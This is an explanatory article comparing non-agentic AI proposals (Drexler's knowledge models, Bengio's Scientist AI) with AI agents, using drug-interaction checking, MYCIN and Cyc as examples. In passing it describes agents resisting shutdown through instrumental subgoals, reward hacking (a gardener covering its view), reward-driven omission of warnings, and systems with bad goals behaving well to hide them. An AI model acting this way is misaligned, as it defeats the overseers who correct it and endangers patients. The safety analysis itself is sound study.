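# Knowledge-Based and Non-Agentic AI as Alternatives to AI Agents

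## What separates an agent from a system that only supplies knowledge?

Knowledge-based and non-agentic AI is a family of proposals for building very capable AI systems that do not pursue goals. An agent here means a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, usually over many steps. A non-agentic system supplies knowledge, predictions or bounded results, and does not select its outputs to achieve goals of its own. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed large stores of knowledge that machines can read and extend, as well as collections of AI services with limited tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. By contrast, the leading companies increasingly aim to build generalist agents that can plan and act across almost every task people do, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues observe in *Superintelligent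 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025).

### Why goals cause concern

When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person can usually read it before anything happens. An agent sends the email or runs the code itself, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, points out that an agent's failures can do harm before anyone can step in.

A less obvious worry is that an agent may pursue goals nobody gave it. Some aims, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping one's present goals intact, help with almost any other aim. Researchers call them instrumental subgoals. A system that renews prescriptions cannot renew any once someone switches it off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such subgoals. Thorstad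 (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this does not follow. Money would help most people with most of their aims, yet most people do not rob banks, because they care about other things too. An argument for catastrophe must show that an AI agent would seek power to an extreme degree and give almost no weight to the people in its way. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to examine the question and takes an intermediate position. He finds that Bostrom's claim is partly true but often predicts little about what an agent will do, except where the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

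That exception is roughly the case Bengio fears. But the whole dispute is about agents. The argument starts from a final goal, so it doesn't apply to a system that has none, and this is much of the appeal of building systems without goals.

### How developers make these systems

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple computing units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the network to predict what comes next in a stretch of text, adjusting the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has learned grammar, many facts, and many errors.

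To do this, the network turns each word or passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like the coordinates of a point. The points lie in a latent space, where similar meanings are close together, so the blood thinner apixaban is near other blood thinners and the painkiller diclofenac is near ibuprofen. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and nobody decides beforehand what each one stands for. Closeness is useful for finding related material, but two drugs can be close because people write about them in similar ways, and the distance between them does not show whether it is safe to take both. A store of knowledge in latent space, such as the large knowledge model that Drexler proposes, therefore has to record claims and their sources as well as points.

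After the prediction stage, most developers add reinforcement learning. They score the model's outputs, using human ratings or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code runs, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In training by prediction, the right answer comes from the data, but reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developers wanted. Thorstad retells a well-known case in which a simulated gardener, rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head.

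A scaffold is the ordinary program code around a model that controls what the model is asked and how its answers are used. Scaffolds give a model tools, such as a web browser or a memory, and are an important source of agency.

### The three properties

Bengio and colleagues break agency down into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness.

Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to use it, including learning, memory and reasoning. Affordances are the ways a system can act on the world. A scale, an example from *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Affordances are easy to undercount, because even a system in a sealed computer can act through the people who read what it writes.

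Goal-directedness is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues ask whether a system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. The laws of physics have no such preference, so gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whether or not someone is sleeping under the tree.

Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness all come in degrees, so a system can be more or less of an agent. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that eliminating any one would be enough to deal with most risks of losing control. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues, who work with Bengio at the research organisation LawZero, made the more cautious claim that removing one property "substantially reduces" the risks. Removing intelligence would defeat the purpose, so Drexler and Bengio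 keep it and limit affordances and goal-directedness instead.

### Two medicines, four systems

Suppose a patient who takes apixaban wants diclofenac for back pain, and a user asks a system whether the two medicines interact. They do, since each can make bleeding more likely, but the response depends on the kind of system.

A knowledge store can return a record but do nothing else. DDInter, a database covered by the review *Drug–drug interaction prediction*, holds 236,834 interactions among 1,833 drugs, with details such as the mechanism, the level of risk and the recommended adjustment. Any goal that influences the entries comes from people, such as an editor who chooses which studies count or a manufacturer who presses for a milder rating. Entries can also be wrong without being influenced by anyone's goal. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant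 Therapy* compared three databases and found that one listed the interaction between apixaban and diclofenac as major, another as moderate and the third as minor. Of the 107 pairs that appeared in all three, the databases agreed on "moderate" for 29 and on "major" for 10. To decide which entry to believe, a reader needs its provenance, the record of where the claim came from.

A predictor takes a statement, such as "this patient will have a bleed within a year if she takes both drugs", and returns a probability. The way it is trained can give it a goal. Suppose that 20 per cent of such patients bleed (the figure is invented). The usual training method, log likelihood, scores the predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and over many patients the best-scoring answer is 0.2. If the developers count every bleed twice, because they consider a missed bleed worse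 than a false alarm, the best-scoring answer becomes (2 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or one third. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained without such weighting has no goal, while one trained with double weight on one class has a preference. The preference here is mild and many doctors would share it, but the output no longer estimates only how likely a bleed is, because it also reflects the developers' view of which outcomes are worse.

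A bounded service takes a job and returns a finished result. The interaction checker of the drug database DrugBank works this way, although it need not involve any AI. A user enters two drugs and gets a severity level, a brief description and references, according to *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients*. If the checker finds nothing, it displays a caution that this does not prove the pair safe. An AI version might read the patient's full medication list, consult a store and a predictor, write a page for the doctor and stop. It would have more affordances than the store, because it could open the patient's file, but it would not follow up on what happened to the patient. The main risk is in how the operator measures success. If a clinic keeps retraining the service towards reports that doctors accept without complaint, the reports will end up omitting warnings that doctors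 find tiresome.

An agent would check for a drug interaction as one step toward a larger goal. To control the patient's pain, it might check the two drugs, rule out diclofenac, message her doctor about an alternative, place the order and ask her a week later whether the new drug helped.

A system in use in Utah goes some way towards this end. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, an AI chatbot. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes how it works. The patient chooses from about 190 medicines and answers a few questions. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewals are sent out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require one. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made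 from January to September. The company reports 97 per cent agreement with doctors and no adverse events. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt in March, citing side effects and drug interactions.

Whether Doctronic is an agent is a question of degree. It has one important affordance, issuing a renewal, and little freedom in how to get there. But that affordance makes its mistakes more serious. A reader misled by a missing database entry may check elsewhere, while the same gap in an automatic renewal can result in the patient getting the pills. The system's goal is set by design, and reinforcement learning could distort it. If an operator rewarded such a system for renewals completed without a clinician, leaving out the question about painkillers would raise its score.

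### The same weights on both sides of the line

A language model can fill any of these roles. Fresh from training by prediction, it has no goal in the sense that Bengio and colleagues give the word, since it only models the text that people write. Yet a few dozen lines of code can turn it into an agent:

1. The scaffold writes the goal and everything that has happened so far into a prompt, and asks what a careful pharmacist would do next.
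2. The model returns a likely continuation, for example "look up the patient's kidney function".
3. The scaffold carries out that step and adds the result to the text.
4. The scaffold calls the model again, until the continuation is that the job is done.

A scaffold, meaning a program that calls a predictive model repeatedly, can make a system that pursues a goal over many steps without changing the model's weights. Each call produces only a prediction, and the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A text file holds the system's goal, and the scaffold defines the actions it can take. This works because the people who wrote the training text had goals of their own, so a prediction of what such a person would do next is also a usable plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could do the same with Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some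 end and having a program execute the answers.

Reinforcement learning can instead put the goal in the model's weights, so the model may favour outcomes that earned reward even when the prompt contains no goal. This makes a large difference to safety because an operator can easily delete a scaffold, but doing so leaves the tendency in the weights of every copy of the model. The tendency is also hard to detect from the model's behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems improve, because behaving well may also help a system with bad goals achieve them.

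Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) judges agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal past obstacles, and leaves intelligence out. This suits the non-agentic programme, since making a predictor more intelligent would not in itself make it more of an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including planning, learning from feedback and autonomy. They call a robotic vacuum cleaner a very limited agent, and note that people do not usually count AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as one. Their account poses a problem for Drexler and Bengio, because they regard acting and learning from the results as a core part of how systems become intelligent. If they are right, it may be hard to keep intelligence while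 removing the other capacities. Whether capability requires goals is a separate dispute.

### A model, a product and an organisation

People often ask whether "the AI" is an agent without saying whether they mean the model or the system, which can differ in agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the two, giving GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A model that only predicts can be part of a product that books, buys and prescribes. Conversely, a company can take a model with strong tendencies of its own and restrict its output to "interaction" or "no interaction".

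An organisation that uses these systems may itself act as an agent. A hospital might run the store, the predictor and the service, and add a program that adjusts their alarm thresholds every quarter according to what saved money. Each part does a bounded job, but the hospital as a whole now steers towards lower costs. The warning about diclofenac may disappear even though no single component aimed to remove it. Chai and Railton accept that an organised group can be an agent, but they have groups of agents in mind. It is an open question how far the same holds for a collection of limited services, which is what Drexler would build.

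*Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) rejects the search for the right level. It argues that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things in a social setting, not a quantity inside a machine, and that companies gain from the attribution because blame can then pass from the developer to the "agent". This does not help an engineer predict what a program will do overnight with access to a pharmacy's ordering system, but it is a good point about responsibility. If an automatic renewal harms a patient in Utah, responsibility can still be traced to the company that wrote the rules for when to call a clinician and to the state officials who let it operate.

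## How would a large knowledge model work?

A drug database such as DDInter has fields for what its editors thought to record, but much of what doctors know does not fit into fields. For example, a doctor may suspect that an interaction matters more in thin, elderly patients. That suspicion and the reasons for it are easy to write in a sentence but hard to enter in a table. Language models can absorb billions of such sentences, but they store the content in their weights, where nobody can look up a single claim or trace its source. Eric Drexler proposes a store that would take in almost anything people can write, keep the claims separate with their sources attached, and hold them in a form that AI systems can read and write directly.

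Drexler developed the idea in two stages. *QNRs* (2021), his 175-page report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a kind of written language for machines. *Large Knowledge Models* (2025), an essay he published in March and updated in July, describes the store of knowledge that machines could build with a similar language.

### Embeddings for words, graphs for syntax

Human knowledge accumulates because people write things down and other people read, correct and extend them. Drexler argues in *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), a two-page summary of the report, that language models could learn from reading but that what they wrote was too unreliable to add to this shared knowledge. Models have become far more reliable since 2021, so it is more urgent to decide where their results should go.

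Drexler considers English a poor medium for the purpose because written words encode the sounds of speech and a sentence must put a web of relations into a single sequence of words. He would replace it with quasilinguistic neural representations, or QNRs. A QNR is a graph, a set of nodes connected by links, in which each node carries an embedding. The embeddings replace words, and the links replace syntax.

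An embedding can be any point in a continuous space, whereas a word is one item from a fixed list. An embedding can therefore stand for a word, a shade of meaning between two words, or something that has no word, such as a particular face. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. According to Drexler's *LLMs and Beyond* (2025), a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size that Meta's Llama models use, has room for more than 10²⁰ embeddings of which no two have a similarity above 0.15. The similarity of two random directions in that space typically differs from 0 by only 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Even a similarity of 0.05 is three times that, so it probably reflects something the model has learned.

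Grammar shows who did what to whom, and linguists usually draw it as a tree. A graph can represent any such tree and can also link one node to many others across several sentences. For example, an invented case report might read, "A woman of 74 who took apixaban started diclofenac for back pain. Nine days later she had a stomach bleed." Drexler prescribes no notation, but this passage could become a graph of seven nodes.

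| Node | What its embedding represents | Its links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a woman of 74 | |
| 2 | apixaban | |
| 3 | diclofenac | |
| 4 | back pain | felt by 1 |
| 5 | taking a medicine | by 1, of 2 |
| 6 | starting a medicine | by 1, of 3, because of 4 |
| 7 | a stomach bleed | in 1, nine days after 6 |

The word "she" no longer appears. The bleed links to the same node as the two medicines, so a program that retrieves node 7 can identify who bled without searching earlier sentences. The link from the bleed to the new medicine means only "after", because the passage suggests a cause without stating one. A translator that inserted a causal link would have changed the evidence while seeming only to reformat it.

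Drexler expects training to shape both the embeddings and the links, so nobody would write these labels by hand. A network could learn by turning text into a graph and the graph back into text, perhaps in another language, and being scored on the final wording. Because embeddings consist of continuous numbers, the training process can trace an error in that wording back through the graph and slightly adjust the part of the network that built it. In a second exercise, part of the graph is hidden and the network has to fill it in. If node 7 were hidden, a network trained on many such cases should treat a bleed as one possibility.

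### Comparing, merging and generalising

Machines that add to one another's work need to recognise when two graphs are about the same thing, combine them, and extract what they share. For these tasks, Drexler adapts operations that logicians already use on exact symbols.

Descriptions can be ordered from general to specific. "A patient took a medicine" is more general than "a woman of 74 took apixaban" and covers it. Unification merges two descriptions into the most general one that satisfies both. If one record describes a woman of 74 taking a blood thinner, another describes a patient taking apixaban in March, and both concern the same event, the merged record is "a woman of 74 took apixaban in March". Generalisation finds the most specific description that covers both. Suppose a second patient took rivaroxaban, another blood thinner, with the painkiller naproxen, and bled from the gums.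 Generalising the two cases gives "a blood thinner with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, followed by a bleed", which is a hypothesis about two classes of drugs.

Let a ≤ b mean that a is at least as specific as b. The merger of a and b is their greatest lower bound, a ∧ b, and their generalisation is their least upper bound, a ∨ b. An ordering in which every pair has both bounds is a lattice.

These operations are brittle when they use exact symbols, because two symbols either match or don't. *Similarity Based Reasoning With Order Sorted Feature Logic* gives the example of a search for thrillers. Ordinary unification would miss *Psycho* if the database lists it as horror, but a system that treats the two genres as similar returns the film with a degree of match. Drexler's "soft" lattice applies the same idea to embeddings. It uses similarity instead of equality, and replaces a blank in a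 logical formula with a partly specified embedding that later information can narrow.

Soft unification can make a new kind of mistake, which is to merge descriptions of different things because they are similar. The representations of apixaban and rivaroxaban lie close together, as would those of two different 74-year-old women with similar histories. Exact unification would not merge either pair. Soft unification returns a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be to allow a merger. Drexler suggests adding penalties based on the lattice to the training, which would presumably push the operations to obey rules such as "merging a description with itself changes nothing". That would make the operations more consistent, but it wouldn't show that the two women are different people.

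### From sources to answers

By 2025 Drexler was writing less about graphs and more about bundles, which are sets of embeddings that together represent a piece of knowledge. A bundle can also include references to other bundles and to ordinary data. *LLMs and Beyond* proposes storing bundles in a vector database, which finds items by closeness of meaning, and storing named things and their exact relations in a graph database. For example, the graph's entry for apixaban could point to bundles about the drug, and a bundle could point to the graph's entry for the journal it came from. Companies already sell both kinds of database.

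A large knowledge model would add several stages of processing around them:

1. Neural networks translate articles, reports and web pages into bundles. Drexler expects the cost to be broadly comparable to that of training a large language model.
2. The system links each bundle to its source, and to whatever the store holds about that source, such as a later retraction.
3. Programs compare bundles on the same subject, filter out errors and combine what is compatible. They go by provenance, by consensus and especially by consilience, which is the agreement of evidence from independent and unrelated sources.
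4. Language models reason from several bundles to conclusions that no single source contains.
5. Each conclusion goes back into the store with links to the bundles it rests on, so that later reasoning can start from it.
6. When a user asks something, a language model turns the question into an embedding, retrieves the nearest bundles, takes them in directly as input and writes an answer in words.

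Drexler expects demand to determine most of the reasoning. Questions that many people ask would get the most work, and obscure parts of the store might stay little changed from the raw sources.

The last stage extends retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique in which a program looks up passages of text and pastes them into a model's prompt. Work on doing this with embeddings instead of text is still early. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) already has a category for latent memories that persist and update. In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026), a small pilot, three of the six designs failed when the memory was small.

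### Why not weights, and why not text?

A language model spreads each fact across billions of numbers that mean nothing individually. *QNR Prospects Are Important for AI Alignment Research*, a 2022 essay by Drexler, mentions that large models had memorised the first 824 digits of pi. He finds it implausible that adjusting a trillion weights is the best way to store the 824th digit. He would keep common sense and frequently used skills in the network and move detailed knowledge outside it, so the network could be smaller and faster.

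An outside store would also be easier to correct than a language model's weights. If the journal retracted the report about the 74-year-old woman, an editor could delete its bundles and follow the links to every conclusion that relied on them. Weights have no such links, and developers cannot reliably remove one report from them without changing anything else.

Removing a report from the store can take more than deleting its entry. If the filtering stage has merged the report with forty others into a single bundle, the system must rebuild that bundle from the forty that remain. Drexler also expects some models to absorb parts of the store into their weights for everyday use, and a deletion would not affect those models until someone retrained them.

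A store of plain text would have all of these advantages over weights too. Its articles have sources, and people can add or remove them without retraining a model. The case for latent space therefore needs a different argument. Drexler's main one is that a model must work out the meaning of a text again each time it reads it, often from a fragment cut out of its context. He adds that putting combined knowledge back into words loses some precision every time, much as rounding at each step makes a long calculation less accurate.

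Drexler also argues that embeddings and graphs are strictly more expressive than language. Assigning an embedding to every word leaves almost the whole space unused, and a graph can reproduce any syntax tree and much else. He is right about what the format can hold, but this does not show that a trained translator would use the extra room well. A translator that blurred "raised the risk" and "did not raise the risk" would lose a distinction that simply copying the text would preserve. People can also read text. Someone could accept everything Drexler says against storing knowledge in weights and still prefer a store of sourced, well-organised text.

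### Three reports or three copies

Provenance can look like mere bookkeeping, but it affects how much anyone should believe. Suppose a doctor wonders whether a new drug interacts with apixaban, and before reading anything puts the odds at 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20 per cent. Suppose also that a report of an interaction is three times as likely to appear if the interaction is real as if it is not. By Bayes's rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by three. Three of them give

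1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/4,

or odds of 27 to 4, a probability of 27/31, about 87 per cent.

Now suppose that the second and third reports merely repeat the first. Once the first exists, the copies are just as likely to appear whether the interaction is real or not, so they multiply the odds by one. The result is

1/4 × 3 = 3/4,

a probability of 3/7, about 43 per cent. If two reports are independent and the third is a copy, the answer is 9/13, about 69 per cent. A doctor who avoids the combination whenever an interaction is more likely than not would decide differently in the first two cases, with three reports on the desk each time.

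The system cannot tell from closeness in latent space whether three reports of the same interaction are independent or copies, because they lie near one another in both cases. It needs a record of where each claim originated. A link to the page where it found the claim is often not enough, because one review may repeat another and a news story may rewrite a press release without crediting it. To count evidence correctly, the system has to trace each claim back to the patients it is based on.

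This arithmetic also weakens one of Drexler's arguments. He observes that language models from American, European and Chinese companies give similar answers to most factual questions, and takes this as a sign that systems come to agree by learning from many sources about a shared world. But the companies trained these models on much of the same text, so the models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers.

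A large knowledge model that builds on its own conclusions needs to record how it reached them. If each step in an argument is right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all steps in a ten-step argument are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the model stored the conclusion as a plain fact, it would use it in later arguments as if it were certain. With the derivation stored as well, a person or machine could later find the weakest step and check it.

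### What Drexler would use it for

Most AI development aims at getting tasks done. Drexler wants some of that effort to go toward working out which tasks are worth doing, and above all toward mapping what technology could make possible. He regards such possibilities as facts, since physics determines whether a machine could work even if nobody has built it. His main example is atomically precise mass fabrication, which he has written about since the 1980s. He believes that old controversies and a scattered literature obscure its prospects, and that a knowledge model could bring the relevant evidence together.

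The other main use is comparing policies. A store could connect each option to facts about what technology allows, where the parties' interests clash or coincide, and what remains uncertain. Drexler hopes this would reveal arrangements that benefit all the rivals, such as a rapid but stepwise change from offensive to defensive military forces. He also mentions ways to verify what others are doing with less loss of privacy. Few people explore these methods because the work draws on cryptography, sensors and institutional design together.

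Drexler acknowledges that the effects of better knowledge are unpredictable and that it would also speed up weapons development and job losses, but on the whole he would "bet on better knowledge leading to better outcomes". The bet is most plausible where ignorance is the main obstacle. But two governments may both know of an arrangement that would benefit them and still reject it because neither trusts the other to comply. Knowing more about their options would help only if it included a convincing way to check compliance.

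### A tool that agents can also read

Drexler describes knowledge models as "tools for expanding human capabilities, not autonomous entities". The store itself fits this description, since it can take almost no actions and has no preferences about outcomes. People could also trace a conclusion back through the recorded steps to its sources, which they cannot do with an answer that comes directly from a network's weights.

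The programs that filter, reason and answer, however, could be biased by what they are rewarded for. If a company rewarded the filter for keeping claims that users liked, the store would gradually fill with agreeable claims, even though each was correctly attributed to its source.

The proposal leaves room for agents. Drexler's 2021 summary lists well-informed agents among the possible applications, and in his 2022 essay he sees safety advantages in having them rely on a shared store. People could correct many agents at once by editing the store, and the agents could learn from science and history instead of by trial and error. *QNR Prospects* (2022), a long blog review of the report, concludes that such stores could in principle make riskier kinds of AI unnecessary, because companies could earn more from AI without making it more agent-like. It adds that the stores would probably also help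 any agents that were built learn faster. The first effect requires companies to be content with what a store can do, but the second does not depend on such restraint. For work that a store cannot do, Drexler relies on a separate proposal for a collection of bounded AI services.

### Is there a definite design?

Readers have found it hard to understand exactly what QNRs are. Under *QNR Prospects Are Important for AI Alignment Research*, one commenter asked for a brief mathematical definition and could not see how a syntax over embeddings would generalise both formal logic and ordinary language. A reader of *QNR Prospects* asked how a program would turn a Wikipedia article into a graph. The reviewer replied that Drexler has in mind rules of composition much looser than those of grammar, but could not clearly resolve the confusion.

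A QNR can be partly defined as a set of nodes, a set of links and a function that assigns each node a list of numbers. The definition still lacks a rule for what such a graph means and when it is true. Formal logic has such rules, so logicians can prove that a valid inference never leads from true statements to a false one. Drexler expects training to settle the meanings, and says there is no sharp line between QNRs and formats already in use. This is a reasonable way to start an engineering programme, but it makes the idea hard to test, because almost any graph with embeddings qualifies as a QNR and a supporter can blame any failure on poor training.

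### Meanings that drift

Another commenter on Drexler's essay pointed out that neither it nor the 2021 summary mentions drift. Concepts change as knowledge grows, and a regulator may redefine what counts as a "major" interaction. Embeddings have a further problem, because their coordinates depend on the network that produced them. When developers replace that network, the point that represented apixaban may represent something else or nothing. *QNR Prospects* suggests that the semantic space probably needs some standardisation. Its reviewer had hoped that volunteers could add QNRs to Wikipedia page by page, but found that adding concepts piecemeal seems to lower the quality, so someone would have to manage the whole more centrally.

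Drexler did not answer the comment about drift, but his 2025 essays partly address it. He expects systems to share latent spaces or translate between them, and points to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. If the hypothesis holds, developers could convert an old store for a new network. They could also keep the original texts and translate them again, which would mean repeating the first stage. The machine-made conclusions are harder to carry over, since they may never have existed as text. The system would have to convert them with some loss or derive them again.

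### Can people read what is in the store?

An embedding moved from a network into a database is still a list of numbers. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, defines latent memory partly as memory that is not stored as human-readable text. A provenance link can identify the article that a bundle came from, but it doesn't show that the bundle represents the article faithfully. A reader could have a network turn the bundle back into words and compare them with the article, but that network might fill a gap in the bundle with something plausible.

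Drexler expects the contents of a large knowledge model to range from clear to obscure. Some structures would follow ordinary language closely, and people could read them in a translation that loses a little meaning. Others would concern things that people could at least outline or draw. In the worst plausible case, people could recognise the topic, such as stars or trees, but little of what the structure conveyed about it. *QNR Prospects* is more optimistic about scale. Finding one belief in a giant network gets harder roughly in proportion to how much the network knows, but understanding one small component of a knowledge store should hardly get harder as the store grows. This is the reviewer's guess, but the reasoning is sound as long as the components are separate.

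A third commenter on Drexler's essay argued that if a powerful learning system does better with representations that people can't understand, then forcing part of it to use readable graphs will push the opaque representations into whatever components the designers left free. Drexler replied that the objection assumes a single agent with a single learning process, whereas he envisions many systems doing different jobs. He argued that designers can give each system enough capacity for its task and little more, which limits how much can be hidden in it. He accepts that systems that drive or converse will contain opaque networks, and expects these to complement the shared store of knowledge. His reply is convincing for a small model with a narrow job, but weaker for the large language models that would do the filtering and reasoning, because they need broad knowledge of their own to do it well.

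### Who decides what is coherent?

Filtering for coherence means treating some claims as noise, but Drexler tries to avoid making the store a judge of what is true. It would represent what people claim to know, along with the evidence, origins and disputes, and he trusts that "impartial representation bends toward truth". He compares the vast science of measuring the Earth's shape with the thin literature of flat-earth theories. That is an easy case, because the amount of published work matches the strength of the evidence. If a manufacturer pays for forty articles based on one trial, only careful tracing of their origins will show how little evidence supports them.

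Atomically precise fabrication is a harder case. Drexler writes that few informed experts doubt its physical possibility, but adds in a footnote that there are remarkably few such experts. A filter that followed consensus might give their view little weight. Giving informed experts extra weight would require someone to decide who counts as informed. Drexler's answer is to have many knowledge models, some of them private, so that no single error spoils them all. This would help more against one biased editor than against mistakes in sources that all the models share.

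Even if a large knowledge model stores conflicting views neutrally, someone must choose how to present them when a user asks a question. The model could include the ratings from all three drug databases, which classed the interaction between apixaban and diclofenac as major, moderate and minor, along with the reasons for each, but a doctor would still have to decide what to prescribe. Drexler leaves the presentation of conflicting views to improved versions of today's language models, which he describes as somewhat censored and somewhat biased, so the companies that train those models would decide which rating the doctor sees first.

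## What have the knowledge stores built so far achieved?

A large knowledge model is still a proposal, but engineers have been building stores of knowledge for machines since the 1970s. The results of this work help to test Drexler's claims about accuracy, correction, tracing and growth. Answers from the older, hand-written stores were easy to trace to their source, but those stores grew very slowly. The newer ones grow easily, but their answers are often hard to trace.

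### Rules for choosing an antibiotic

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on drugs for serious infections. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules based on specialists' judgement, which grew from 200 in the first version to almost 500 by 1978. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives some examples. Rule 37 classifies a bacterium that has not been identified for certain as a member of the family Enterobacteriaceae if it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic. This classification has a certainty of 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Another rule excludes five antibiotics outright when the patient has meningitis.

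MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To find a bacterium's family, it collected every rule that drew a conclusion about the family and checked each rule's conditions. Some conditions depended on further rules, and for others the program asked the doctor. When two rules supported the same conclusion with certainties x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so 0.8 and 0.5 gave 0.9. This formula treats the rules as separate pieces of evidence, so if two rules relied on the same laboratory finding, the combined certainty would be too high.

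*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. The program, five specialists from Stanford's faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose a treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, shuffled the prescriptions and sent them to eight specialists elsewhere, who did not know that a computer had written any of them. These specialists rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the five faculty members and 30 per cent for the student.

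MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best faculty member received 50, so the test shows that written rules could match specialists on a narrow task, but not that the program was better than a good specialist. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable infection. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every one, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. The study's main weakness is its small size. MYCIN also depended on people to examine the patients and record their findings.

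MYCIN did well on correction and tracing. A doctor could ask the program to justify its advice. In one case, the recommended drug combination had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, and MYCIN could suggest it because its developers kept the rules up to date. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) mentions that doctors had come to prefer one antibiotic, nafcillin, to the similar methicillin because of reports of kidney inflammation, and that the knowledge base needed continual updating with such findings. A few experts could keep the rules for meningitis current, but doing the same for everything people know was much harder.

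### Cyc and the price of common sense

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to do roughly that. Programs like MYCIN broke down as soon as a problem went beyond what their builders had foreseen, and Lenat thought they lacked the common sense that people fall back on. Cyc was meant to supply that common sense one rule at a time. Lenat (1995) describes machine learning and language understanding as "free-lunch tactics" that his team avoided when building Cyc.

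Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cyc's staff looked at random pieces of text for things the writer had left unsaid. If a sentence describes someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head belongs to the horse, because barns don't have heads. An employee would turn this into a rule, look for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads", and write it in a formal language. A good general rule could replace a huge number of specific ones. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million entries. The team instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups do not overlap unless one contains the other.

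A program can use such rules to infer things that nobody entered. Lenat and Marcus give the example of inferring whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program has rules that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. The steps serve as an explanation, and Cyc can give the source of every fact and rule it used. Each rule has exceptions, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

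Cyc can also hold conflicting views, which Drexler wants from a large knowledge model. Each rule belongs to one or more contexts, about 10,000 of which have names. Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one, and a context can also hold what a particular person believes.

Speed was a harder problem, because general reasoning is extremely slow in a language that can express almost anything people say. By 2023 Cyc had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, including one for balancing chemical equations, and used the fastest one for each problem. Lenat says the team quietly turned off the general-purpose reasoner after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

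Cyc needed people's time more than any other resource. In *Cyc*, a critical history presented as an obituary, Liu counts 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades. That works out at one rule for every eight minutes of work, which is little time to notice something obvious, put it into logic, generalise it and resolve any conflict with existing rules. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams usually got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent.

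In 2002, the company Vulcan began a rare direct comparison of knowledge-based programs. Three teams, one of them from Lenat's company Cycorp, had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. People then translated 100 new exam questions into each program's formal language, and chemistry professors graded the answers. All three programs scored close to the average student. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others, but the extra knowledge brought no measurable advantage. Some of the Cycorp program's explanations ran to more than 16 pages, and the professors complained that the important steps were hard to find. The encoding cost each team about $10,000 a page, or $10 million for a 1,000-page textbook at the same rate.

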